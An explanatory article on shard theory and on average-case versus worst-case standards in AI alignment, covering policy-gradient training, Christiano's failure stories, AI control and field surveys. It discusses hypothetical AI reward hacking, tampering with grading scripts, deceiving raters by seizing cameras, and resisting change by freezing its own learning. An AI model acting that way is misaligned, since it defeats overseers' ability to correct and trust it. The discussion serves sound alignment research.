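# Shard theory and the average-case standard for judging learned values

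## What shard theory claims about learned values

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, began it in 2022. They think that training by reward gives an agent many values, each active only in some situations, and that researchers can learn to predict those values from the details of the training. Supporters tend to judge a plan for AI by what training will probably produce, while many critics ask whether the plan would still work if training produced the worst system it could.

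Shard theory has always had few adherents. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope named only himself and Turner as people who called themselves shard theorists. He considered Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI in mind, close to shard theory, though Byrnes didn't use the label. Others came to the theory through MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. One of them, David Udell, wrote the first overview of the theory. Turner later joined Google DeepMind and resigned in 2026, objecting in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) to the company's sale of AI to the military without restrictions.

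### Reward, policy and pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule or a human judge gives the result a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system based on the reward. The system's policy is its rule for turning situations into actions. In modern AI the policy is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, that typically assigns a probability to each available action.

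Policy-gradient training changes those probabilities directly. The network samples an action. If the reward comes out higher than usual, the algorithm nudges the numbers so that the same action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it comes out lower, less likely. Then the cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, gives the example of an agent that earns reward for putting away trash: the update strengthens whatever computations inside the network produced that action, and these may then carry over to other situations. The reward sets the direction and size of an adjustment. Nothing in the procedure hands the network a description of reward as a thing to aim for, which is where Turner's argument that reward is not the agent's goal begins. (Nothing in it stops the network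 from coming to aim for reward, either.)

In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, the network learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text for language models. Pope described the models of 2023 as getting most of their cognition from prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top". The order matters for shard theory because the network already has concepts when reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement can tie behaviour to them.

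### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby who comes to value juice. At first the baby flails more or less at random. When juice happens to land on the baby's tongue, the sugar activates reward circuitry that the genome wired in, and the brain strengthens the computations that were running just before. The brain has no good way to tell which of them led to the juice. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, guesses at a crude rule that strengthens every computation from the last thirty seconds except those that were already running before then. Such a rule strengthens stray twitches along with useful reaching. But twitches don't reliably lead to more juice, so they gain little strength over time, while "reach for the pouch when the pouch is in view" keeps leading to juice and being strengthened.

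The same process can reinforce other behaviours. If crying brings an adult with the pouch, the next sip strengthens the crying as well as the reaching. (Udell's example of this step uses a lollipop.) Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, and so develops a world model, an internal picture of what is where and what leads to what. Once the world model contains something like a concept of juice, reinforcement can link behaviour to that concept instead of to a patch of colour, and the baby can look for juice that is out of sight.

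This bundle of computations is the juice shard. In general, a shard is a learned influence on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and active in some contexts. Turner uses "value" for the same thing. In this sense, people value doing well at school if some influence in their heads favours, across a range of situations, plans that lead to good grades or the respect of classmates. Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as "bidding" for plans. This means that an active juice shard makes the kinds of plan that led to juice before more likely. The shard need not do any planning itself. A baby with one shard for juice and another for playing with adults may turn back and forth between the two, which would be odd for an agent with a single fixed goal.

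Adults do a version of this too. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of people who won't keep Oreos near them because they know they would want to eat them, and Pope explained the habit in terms of shards. Someone who always traded off biscuits against fitness at the same rate would have no reason to keep Oreos out of reach. Doing so makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one shard, while another shard, active in calmer moments, favours a future with fewer Oreos.

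### From brains to networks

The original essay, "The shard theory of human values", rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts out close to random. Pope's more careful version is that the genome sets its broad structure but stores very little behaviour there.
- The brain learns by predicting its own sensory input.
- The brain also does reinforcement learning, driven by reward circuitry that the genome specifies.

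If all three hold, the genome can reward sugar, or perhaps a smile, but it cannot encode loyalty to friends in the cortex, so loyalty has to be learned. CHAI's notice of the essay, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), sketches how: a friend smiles, the reward circuitry fires, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time together or to tell a joke.

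Developers also train language models roughly by prediction plus reward, which is the first reason Pope and Turner treat human development as evidence about AI. Pope also gives a more ambitious reason. Nobody can list everything that human values contain, so an engineer who works from a list will miss some of it. Pope compares two ways of reproducing a painting. A photograph matches the colours better than any copyist could, but it loses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A person painting a second canvas reproduces some of that without ever having thought about it. Repeating the process that made human values might likewise reproduce features that nobody knew to ask for.

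Pope points out that blind people hold much the same moral values as sighted people, though their sensory data differ enormously and evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness. This is good evidence that values don't depend on the exact sensory data a person receives. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because blind and sighted people share the same inborn reward circuitry and grow up in the same societies, while an AI system differs from humans in its rewards as well as its data.

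Shard theory makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that human values grow out of fairly simple reward-driven learning over a lifetime. The second is that reinforcement learning gives neural networks context-dependent values too, and that developers can predict and shape them. Because a network starts out blanker than a newborn, the claim about networks could be true even if evolution specifies some human values directly. The claim about people could also be true even if the rewards that AI companies use produce something quite unlike human values.

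Support for shard theory's account of human values is mixed. Many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives them from each person's history of reward (though genes could act through the reward circuitry, by making one child's respond more strongly to smiles than another's). The essay *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds the theory's emphasis on context similar to conditioning in psychology, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local. Udell, writing from within the programme, points out that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no new reward or punishment. A crude credit-assignment rule in the old parts of the brain can't explain this. Pope conceded on AXRP that most of the theory's successes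 are facts about people that everyone already knew.

### Nine theses and a missing definition

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan summarised the shard theory programme in nine theses. He was not a member of the group and warned that he had probably misrepresented it in places. Most of the programme's optimism rests on the theses in italics.

1. Agents are well modelled as collections of shards.
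2. *Shards mostly attach to concepts in the agent's world model, and not to raw sensations or to reward.*
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. *The reward function is a poor description of what the trained agent pursues.*
5. Shards that act strategically across many contexts come to control the agent.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the path its training took, and rather little on its architecture.
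7. *Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards.*
8. "Goal misgeneralization", in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, is not a problem that alignment researchers need to solve separately.
9. The theory is a good model of how human values form.

If values attach to concepts, a crude reward can still produce a good value. A developer who rewards helpful conduct doesn't need a mathematical definition of helpfulness, provided that the model already has the concept and that reinforcement attaches a value to it. Reinforcement might instead attach the value to "what the rater likes", a concept that a model trained on a lot of text also has. If reward does not define the goal, an agent can turn out well despite a flawed reward or badly despite a flawless one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that developers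 can use the schedule of rewards to steer which values the model learns.

Chan accepted that a suitable schedule exists in principle but expected it to be very hard to find. Path dependence adds to the difficulty, because a process that is sensitive to the order of experiences may also be sensitive to accidents. Chan illustrated this with four small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used on clock faces. They trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in their random starting points. Three learned a solution built on four main frequencies, and the fourth learned one built on three. An earlier network of the same kind had used five. This is weak evidence about the thesis itself, because frequencies are very different from values, but it does count against assuming that the same training always produces the same result.

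The more basic complaint was that nobody had said precisely what a shard is. Chan knew of no procedure for finding the shards in a trained network, and no account of how bids combine into an action or how much weight each shard carries. Without these, it is too easy to explain almost any behaviour in terms of shards after the fact. The theory does rule some things out. Pope's example is that people should have no inborn dread of tall sunflowers, because no reward circuit responds to sunflowers, and this prediction is correct. More detailed questions often had no answer. When the host of AXRP asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope replied that an opinion on this "would be overstepping my epistemic grounding". Turner has since said that "shard frame" would have been a better name, and *Team Shard*, the MATS page where Turner and a colleague recruit junior researchers,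 still lists a firmer mathematical footing as work to be done.

### Why shard theorists reject the outer and inner split

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into two parts and hold that solving both would, in theory, solve the whole. Outer alignment means finding an objective, such as a reward function, whose pursuit would give people what they want. Inner alignment means producing a system that pursues that objective, rather than a different one that coincided with it during training.

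Turner thinks developers make their job harder if they try to capture what they want in an objective, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Suppose the objective is how good a plan looks to a very wise judge. An AI that cares only about the judge's score has a reason to search for plans that fool the judge, because it doesn't care whether the plans are good. The developers then need robust grading, an evaluation rule that stays correct for every plan the AI could consider, including plans chosen to fool it. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind will always contain errors for a superintelligent searcher to find.

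Turner also thinks the reward doesn't have to express the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats when its front paws leave the ground, even though lifting the paws isn't the goal. For his last argument, Turner turns to human values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising the output of his reward circuitry or seeking the conditions that trigger it. Measured against that circuitry, his love of his comrades is an inner alignment failure, and so are altruism and devotion to family. As far as anyone knows, human values have never arisen in any other way. Pope and Turner conclude that researchers should learn to produce the right inner alignment failure instead of trying to prevent all such failures.

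The argument from people is suggestive, but it draws on one species, whose reward circuitry evolution had a very long time to adjust, and many people still turn out badly. Chan also defended the split as convenient because it lets one group work on better human feedback while another studies how goals go astray. A perfect objective may also be unnecessary if the overseer is smarter than the system it oversees and improves along with it. Turner's case is strongest against the strict plan, which calls for one flawless objective and a single-minded agent. It mostly doesn't apply to looser uses of the two terms, as Turner acknowledges for some of them.

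One practical consequence is that developers should pay more attention to early and middle training. Turner points out that a very capable AI that didn't want to change could set its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward would change it. Developers should therefore instil any values they hope to instil before then, while supervision is still comparatively easy.

### A prosaic plan

Shard theory assumes that advanced AI will come from neural networks, pretraining and reinforcement learning, or from similar methods. Research that makes this assumption is called prosaic alignment. Because shard theory describes what rewards do to a network, it has little to offer if powerful AI is built some other way. Pope thinks this risk is small, and told AXRP that alternatives tend either not to work or to amount to the same thing. Pope's example was replacing the usual training algorithm with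 simulated evolution, which gives a worse version of the same result.

Udell's *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022) proposes an alignment plan based on shard theory. The first two steps are to master the theory of how values form in trained systems and to build tools for reading a model's chain of thought, the running text in which it works through a problem. Researchers then use both to instil a target value in a powerful language model, and work on the rest of the alignment problem with that model's help. Udell's candidate values are corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), niceness and libertarianism. Udell acknowledges that the first two steps contain nearly all of the original problem.

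Udell's team had only just started trying to train GPT-J, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning on text adventure games, after finding that the weaker GPT-2 tended to make up invalid moves, such as announcing that it had got the gold out of the locked box. John Wentworth, who was supervising the team, objected that words are only a trace of a model's real thoughts, and that small toy systems would be better for learning how networks represent values. Udell answered that very small agents would teach little about large ones, and that agents in richer games such as Minecraft were so clumsy that nobody could tell whether an action reflected a value or a mistake. The team hoped to force as much of the computation as possible into visible text and study the rest with other tools, but Wentworth's objection still applies to any computation that the text leaves out.

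In Udell's overview, the plan can succeed partially. Training might leave an agent with some human values among "a lot of other random alien nonsense shards", and Udell expects the human ones to bargain with the others as the agent grows more capable. Udell reckons that even a small share of what such an agent could eventually achieve would be an enormous amount. This depends on the human shards keeping their influence, though, and Chan's fifth thesis describes how weaker shards lose theirs. Udell estimated that the attempt at a theory would probably fail.

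## What average case and worst case mean for an alignment claim

Udell argues for a partial success by multiplying a very large benefit by the chance of getting it. Someone who asks whether the alien shards could ever push out the human ones may accept all of Udell's probabilities and still reject the plan, because they apply a different standard. Alignment researchers call the two standards average-case and worst-case, terms also used in computer science. A sorting algorithm can be fast on most lists and very slow on a few, and how much the slow cases matter depends on who chooses the lists.

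### An expectation and a maximum

Suppose that a plan could meet various possibilities. Write p(x) for the probability of possibility x, and h(x) for the harm that the plan leads to if x turns out to be the case. The average-case standard judges the plan by its expected harm, which is each harm multiplied by its probability, all added together:

E[h] = Σ p(x) × h(x)

The worst-case standard needs a stated set of possibilities, S, and judges the plan by the largest harm anywhere in that set:

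M = max h(x), for x in S

Under either standard, the plan passes if the number falls below some limit.

Calculating the expectation requires probabilities, and for advanced AI nobody has more than guesses. The maximum doesn't require them, but it depends entirely on what S contains. If S contains everything conceivable, every plan fails, because we can conceive of an AI that hides its intentions perfectly until nobody can stop it. So people who use the worst-case standard argue about what belongs in S. They often settle this by asking what is plausible, which again relies on probability.

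If S includes everything with nonzero probability, the expected harm cannot exceed the maximum, so a plan that passes the worst-case standard also passes the average-case standard at the same limit. The reverse is not always true. A low average still limits the probability of a catastrophe, because the probability of a harm of size t or more is at most E[h]/t. For example, a plan with an expected harm of one death has at most a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

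Expected harm is also different from typical harm, and people who talk loosely about the average case often mean the typical one. Suppose that 99 training runs in 100 produce a kind AI and the other produces an AI that kills everybody. The typical outcome is excellent, but the expected harm is roughly 80 million deaths. The procedure's usual result therefore doesn't show that it meets the average-case standard.

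### Four things to average over

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, draws the contrast in *Defining alignment research* (2024). Most machine learning research improves a model's average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model expects nobody to notice. One commenter objected that it isn't clear what distribution the average is over. There are at least four candidates:

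- The situations that one trained system meets. The average depends on the requests people usually send it, and the worst case on the most dangerous request that anyone could send.
- The systems that one training procedure might produce. The random starting point, the order of the data and the sampled actions all vary, so one recipe can yield different networks, as it did with Chan's modular addition.
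- The systems consistent with observed behaviour. An AI may have passed every test because it is honest, or because it recognised the tests. The worst case is the most harmful system that would have given the same results, even if training would hardly ever produce it.
- The assumptions about how AI works. Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, for example, and a plan may work only if it does.

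One claim can mix the two standards. For example, the claim "Nine runs in ten produce a system that does no serious harm in any situation" is worst-case over situations and probabilistic over training runs. Two people can therefore mean quite different things by "worst case."

### Two systems with the same average

A system that makes a $100 error on one task in 100 does the same average harm, $1 per task, as a system that makes a $1 million error on one task in a million. But the second system's worst error costs 10,000 times as much.

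Ordinary testing makes the second system look better. A developer who tries each system on 1,000 random tasks will see about ten errors from the first, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the second fail. The developer would need about three million random tasks for a 95% chance of catching the serious error.

The average also holds only if tasks keep arriving in the same proportions. If an attacker learns which task triggers the expensive error and sends that task every time, the second system's average harm rises from $1 per task to $1 million. The same attack on the first system raises its average to only $100.

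The arithmetic carries over to training. A procedure that always produces a system costing $10,000 has the same expected harm as one with a 1% chance of producing a system that costs $1 million. A company that trains a single flagship model draws once from this distribution, so in 99 cases out of 100 the riskier procedure will look perfect. (Whether an irreversible loss should count for more than its share of the average is a further question.)

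### Six reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), he distinguishes six.

The reason for a worst-case standard that comes closest to requiring a true maximum is that something is optimising against the developers. If ten clever people check the actions that an unaligned AI proposes, the AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, the developers are not safe, because the AI is searching for those actions. This reason concerns the range of situations, since an adversary chooses which situation comes up. It also motivates the demand for robust grading.

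Another reason is that most of the available possibilities are bad. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training has more paths to a deceptive system than to a robustly aligned one. Their argument concerns the systems that a training procedure might produce, and Shlegeris points out that it differs from the argument about adversaries. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, isn't looking for the most harmful network. If half of the policies it might find were aligned, the chance of survival would be one half. So it matters how common the bad systems are, and a rare one that nobody ever trains does no harm. (Shlegeris admitted to having mixed up these two arguments until just before writing the essay.)

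Shard theorists can fairly reply to some critics that the mere existence of a harmful network that would score well in training doesn't refute a claim about what training usually produces. But if training does produce a misaligned AI, the argument about adversaries applies to it at once, and blocking some of its ways of getting through training achieves little if others remain open.

Shlegeris takes the next reason from cryptography, where researchers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a method that survives this assumption also works in easier conditions. Alignment researchers do the same when they design a training method on the assumption that they'll have no tools for reading a network's internals. They may well expect to have such tools, but want a method that doesn't rely on them. This is a worst case over assumptions about how AI works.

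People may also assume the worst because their work will do the most good in that case. Suppose that humanity's chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses relative to the difficulty of the problem. The slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same amount of progress helps about 25 times as much at even odds. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on worlds that are worse than expected. Someone who expects disaster should work on worlds that are better than expected, so this reason can also support optimistic assumptions. These are again assumptions about AI, in particular about how hard alignment is.

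Shlegeris calls another reason "Murphyjitsu". A terrorist is unlikely to join the people who label an AI's training data and poison the data, but Shlegeris thinks there are probably 100 other failures about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 39%. This is an average-case calculation, even though each failure sounds like a worst case. The poisoning example is about what training might produce, but other failures could be about the situations a finished system meets.

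Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, contributed the last reason, that people's plans tend to go worse than they expect. This is an argument for assigning more probability to the less convenient assumptions about AI, and it doesn't involve a maximum.

Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on the cases where they would. The arguments from cryptography and from impact are of the second kind, so they are not reasons to think a plan will fail. None of the six arguments is mainly about the systems consistent with observed behaviour. The argument about adversaries does bear on them, though, because an AI working against its overseers can choose how to behave when they test it.

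### Christiano's search for a failure story

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made worst-case thinking a research method. He wants a training algorithm that can compete with ordinary ones and never produces an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Most proposals depend on facts about what neural networks tend to learn and how they generalise, but Christiano wants one that works however those facts turn out. He therefore takes the worst case over assumptions about how AI works and, through them, over the systems that training might produce.

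Christiano alternates between thinking of an algorithm and trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough for him to revise the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely.

For example, suppose an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each of its actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and makes them show a fictional scene that looks better than any real future could. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain. His method required only that the story be consistent with what is known about the world.

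Failure stories must withstand scrutiny too. To challenge a later proposal, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. This is impossible because the AI would have to include its own computer in the simulation. In a revised story, the AI merely uses concepts that are lower-level than human ones or alien to people. That story held up, so the proposal still needed repair or replacement.

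Christiano gives practical reasons for working this way. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and toy examples become useful because the algorithm is supposed to work on those too. Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that seems to survive, but failing to think of a failure story doesn't prove that there isn't one. The set of failure stories is also rather vague, because nobody can completely specify a story about the world. In computer science, the worst case may be one particular graph, which a theorist can write down completely. If every algorithm fails, Christiano may add an assumption that makes the problem solvable and throw out the stories that violate it.

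Turner has criticised a closely related method, in which a Builder makes proposals and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Turner argued that researchers keep adding speculative dangers to their assumptions until they are exploring a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions, when an experiment might have shown that the danger was small. Turner accepted that this criticism applied more to how people practise the method than to its ideal version. Demski replied that the Breaker's counterexamples have to be plausible. For example, if a plan fails only when ten coins all land tails, the chance of failure is about one in 1,000, which may be too high. With billions of coins, the chance is too small to worry about.

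Because Demski allows probabilities in this way, his position is closer to Turner's than the terms "average case" and "worst case" suggest. They still disagreed about how much experiments on today's systems can reveal about far more capable ones. Turner thought such experiments could reduce the uncertainty substantially, while Demski was unwilling to assume that what holds for today's systems will hold for more capable ones.

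### Prosaic and average-case are separate labels

Researchers who work on today's methods can still hold them to a worst-case standard. Christiano, for example, has sought worst-case guarantees for ordinary machine learning. Prosaic and foundational research differ in subject: prosaic researchers study today's methods, while foundational researchers try to work out what learning, agency or values are in general, so that their results don't depend on those methods.

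The field's main survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, includes all four combinations. It lists live research agendas and gives most of them a "target case", as does the 2025 edition, produced by Arb Research. The table below has one programme for each combination and counts the 2024 edition's label "optimistic" as "average".

| | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic** | Iterative alignment | AI control |
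| **Foundational** | Andrew Saxe's toy models of learning | Agent foundations |

Iterative alignment means nudging a pretrained model towards good behaviour by optimising its outputs, as most AI companies do when they train on human feedback. The survey used to call this "prosaic alignment", which may have encouraged people to merge the two distinctions. In AI control, researchers put a misaligned model into a simulated deployment and test whether their safeguards catch it before it causes a catastrophe. They work with ordinary language models, but assume the worst about the models' goals. Researchers in agent foundations try to define concepts like agency and optimisation mathematically, hoping to design systems that stay safe even when they reason about themselves.

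The remaining cell was the hardest to fill. Saxe's group studies cases of learning simple enough to analyse mathematically. The 2024 edition labelled the group's target case "optimistic?" and noted that only part of the group's work concerns safety.

### Target cases in the field surveys

Arb Research defines an agenda's target case as the part of the distribution over alignment difficulty that the agenda aims to help with. In Arb's optimistic case, among other things, a model's written reasoning is faithful, pretraining instils values, and deception doesn't appear without practice. The pessimistic case lies between this and the worst case, in which power-seeking is widespread and models can hide messages in their text or manipulate their own training.

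The idea comes from Ngo, whose essay has a table with average-, pessimistic- and worst-case columns, but the surveys use it differently. Ngo was mainly asking how often a model misbehaves across situations, whereas the surveys' cases describe how favourable the facts about AI would have to be for an approach to work. This may be why they disagree about training on human feedback. Ngo counts it as pessimistic-case work, while the 2024 survey calls its target case optimistic and the 2025 edition calls it average.

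The 2025 edition also applies the average-case label to inoculation prompting, a method Turner has worked on. Developers using it ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training, so that the misbehaviour is less likely to make the model worse in general. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025), the web version of the entry, names Turner and Alex Cloud. It lists "Average Case" as the target and gives several assumptions, such as that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities and that the model learns roughly human concepts. The long version of the survey gives the same label and assumptions for the whole group of iterative methods, so they are poor evidence of what Turner believes about inoculation prompting.

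Shard theory has an entry in the 2024 edition, under the heading "(Descendents of) shard theory". The entry names Turner and Pope, describes the programme as having become more experimental, and lists its target case as "optimistic". The same edition labels Byrnes's work on the brain circuits behind social instincts "worst-case", although Pope considered Byrnes close to shard theory. People can evidently agree on much of a theory about where values come from and still prepare for very different degrees of difficulty.

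None of these labels deserves much weight. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and they call the target cases their best guess. Some labels changed between editions with no obvious change in the work. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into interpretable parts, went from pessimistic to average, and the study of how structure develops during training went from pessimistic to worst-case.

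According to the 2024 entry, shard theorists hope to find training approaches that "increase the chance" that human-friendly shards have substantial influence. Turner also reasons about what training is likely to produce. In comments on the summary that Chan posted as LawrenceC, Turner estimated about a 2–5% chance that trained agents end up making decisions primarily based on reward or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

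Such probabilities hold only for a particular kind of training. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner found it implausible that developers would produce a schemer, an AI that secretly works against them, just by scaling up pretraining and adding light reinforcement learning from human feedback. One reader asked about a different method, in which a capable AI trains for an extremely long time on tasks that reward outcomes, until it learns to pursue goals in many kinds of circumstances. Turner could be right about the first method and still be wrong about the second. The 2024 survey includes a similar warning that language models might lose some of their safety properties because their earlier training hadn't involved much reinforcement learning.

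Shard theory therefore relies on the average over training outcomes, in which each system that a specified and realistic training procedure might produce is weighted by how likely the procedure is to produce it.

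## Predicting values from the rewards that training actually gives

Weighing the outcomes of training by their probability requires a way to tell which outcomes are probable. Shard theorists look at what the system did during training, which of its actions earned reward, and in what order. The main statement of this approach is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which grew out of conversations with Pope. Turner thought a sufficiently capable system was unlikely to end up pursuing its own reward, because reward can change a system only through things that the system has actually done. Many people at the time expected that such a system would pursue its reward.

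The "reward optimizer" that Turner's essay argues against is an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Given a choice between pizza with no reward and reward with no pizza, it chooses the reward. An agent that earns plenty of reward by putting trash away doesn't count, and neither does an agent that cares about reward a little alongside other things, as Turner thinks many people do.

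The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Reward affects a network only through updates, and each update uses only what the agent did.
2. No realistic agent tries everything, so training never reinforces some behaviour that would have earned a lot of reward.
3. The thoughts behind the behaviour that does earn reward are mostly about the task, not about reward.
4. The values to expect therefore depend on the path that training takes, and not on which conceivable policy would earn the most.

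### What a single update uses

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent makes one attempt at a task, called an episode, and the algorithm then changes the network by this rule:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

- θ is the full set of adjustable numbers in the network. The arrow means that the expression on the right replaces the old values.
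- πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to aₜ, the action it took at step t, in the situation sₜ.
- ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the numbers so that this action becomes more likely as fast as possible. The sign Σₜ adds up these directions over all the steps in the episode.
- R is the total reward for the episode, and b is a baseline, often the average reward in recent episodes, which sets what counts as a higher reward than usual.
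- α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the change.

Suppose an agent can drop trash in the bin, for a reward of 1, or on the floor, for a reward of 0. It starts out choosing each half the time. The probability that it chooses the bin is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training adjusts. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, one drop in the bin raises that probability from 50% to about 51.2%. One drop on the floor raises it by the same amount, because the reward is below the baseline and so the algorithm makes the floor less likely.

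Adding a hidden button that gives a reward of a million doesn't change training at all if the agent never presses it. R is the reward for what the agent did, and the rule has no term for the reward the agent could have received by doing something else.

Textbooks describe REINFORCE as climbing towards higher expected reward, which is also correct. The update points that way when averaged over all the actions the agent might take, and the button counts in proportion to its probability times its reward. With a probability of one in a billion, it adds 0.001 to the expected reward per episode. But a real training run consists only of the updates that actually occur, and in nearly every run the button contributes nothing to them. The average update can therefore differ from the typical one, just as expected harm can differ from typical harm.

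Training generally reinforces only what the agent has tried, but it can also strengthen untried actions, because the same parameters produce all of a network's actions and an update to one can affect others. Turner's example is a person who already runs away from wolves, meets a bear, and learns from the fright to run away from large furry animals in general. Similarly, rewarding a model for one kind of cheating may make it more likely to cheat in ways it has never tried. Developers therefore can't conclude that training won't produce a behaviour just because the behaviour never came up.

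### Rewards the agent never finds

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much future reward each state can lead to, and repeatedly passes those values back to neighbouring states. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it. Turner replies that the conditions for such theorems don't hold in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody will build agents that explore like that.

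How much protection this gives depends on probabilities. Suppose that an agent has the same probability, p, of tampering with its reward in every episode. The chance that it tampers at least once in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a billion and N is a million, the chance is about 0.1%. In about 999 of 1,000 training runs, tampering never happens, so the algorithm cannot reinforce it, however much reward it would have brought.

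But suppose that, with the same reward function, pretraining included a lot of text about grading scripts and how people cheat them, and this raised p to one in a thousand. Over a million episodes, the agent should then tamper about 1,000 times, and the chance that it never does is effectively zero. The chance that it tampers at least once passes one half when p is about one in 1.4 million.

An agent that tampers once may not learn to keep doing it. If tampering had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in each episode, and one success made it ten times as likely, it would still happen only once in 100 million episodes. If the chance were one in a thousand, the agent would soon tamper again, and each success would make the next more likely.

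This feedback also makes the constant probability a simplification, since real training changes p with every update. To illustrate with made-up rates, if p started at one in a thousand and halved every 1,000 episodes because the agent was settling into honest habits, the chance that it ever tampered would be about 76%. If p instead started at one in a billion but doubled every 50,000 episodes because similar shortcuts kept earning reward, the agent would tamper about 75 times in a million episodes, mostly near the end. A developer who wants to use the argument has to know both the starting probability and how training will change it.

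### From actions to values

An update makes an action more likely, but the same action can come from different motives. To infer an agent's values from its actions, Turner has to make a claim about what the agent was thinking.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something an agent would naturally want, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever an AI puts trash away, so that the updates build mostly on computations about trash. Later the AI learns that the button exists and that pressing it would reinforce whatever it had just done. Turner asks why the AI would want to press the button, since its training has given it reasons to put trash away but no particular reason to seek reinforcement.

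An AI that cares about putting trash away may even have a reason not to press the button. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing the button instead, and the trash would then stay where it was. Turner thinks most people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason. By the time they understand what a drug would do to them, they care about other things.

Pope added that such an AI would probably still want control of the button, to prevent anyone from using it to change the AI's values. Pope classed this as seeking power rather than reward, though the difference may be small for the people holding the button.

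An agent might also press the button by accident early in training, before it could foresee the consequences, and the algorithm would then reinforce the pressing. Turner's solution is to keep the button away from the AI until the AI understands what pressing it would do. This works if there's one button and the developers know where it is. But a language model that writes and runs programs may be able to reach its test files, the timer and the grading script, and any of them could serve as a button.

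The shakiest step in the argument is from reinforced actions to reinforced thoughts. In the original essay, Turner claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. These methods change the network's weights in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more likely, which may or may not strengthen the thoughts that produced it. Turner expects updates to follow a network's existing concepts because that is easier, but acknowledges that describing updates in English is speculative.

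### Does training select for wanting reward?

A common objection to Turner is that training favours systems that get more reward, so it should produce systems that want reward.

Turner replies that the same argument would wrongly predict that people care mainly about passing on their genes, since evolution selected them for doing so. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that reliably goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as hard for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

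Chan replied that this works less well as training becomes broader. Red objects are a good guide to reward only while every goal is red. If the system is also trained on mazes with goals of many colours, then on programming and then on poetry, fewer features will coincide perfectly with reward. Systems that pursue an imperfect stand-in will lose out to systems that represent reward and pursue it directly. Chan thought some form of reward hacking was quite likely by default, though far from inevitable.

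Turner's essay had already raised this possibility. A broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward in every task, while reinforcing thoughts about mazes only in maze tasks. But broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and Turner pointed out that wanting reward is only one motive for doing them. A system could learn one value for mazes and another for poems, as shard theory would suggest.

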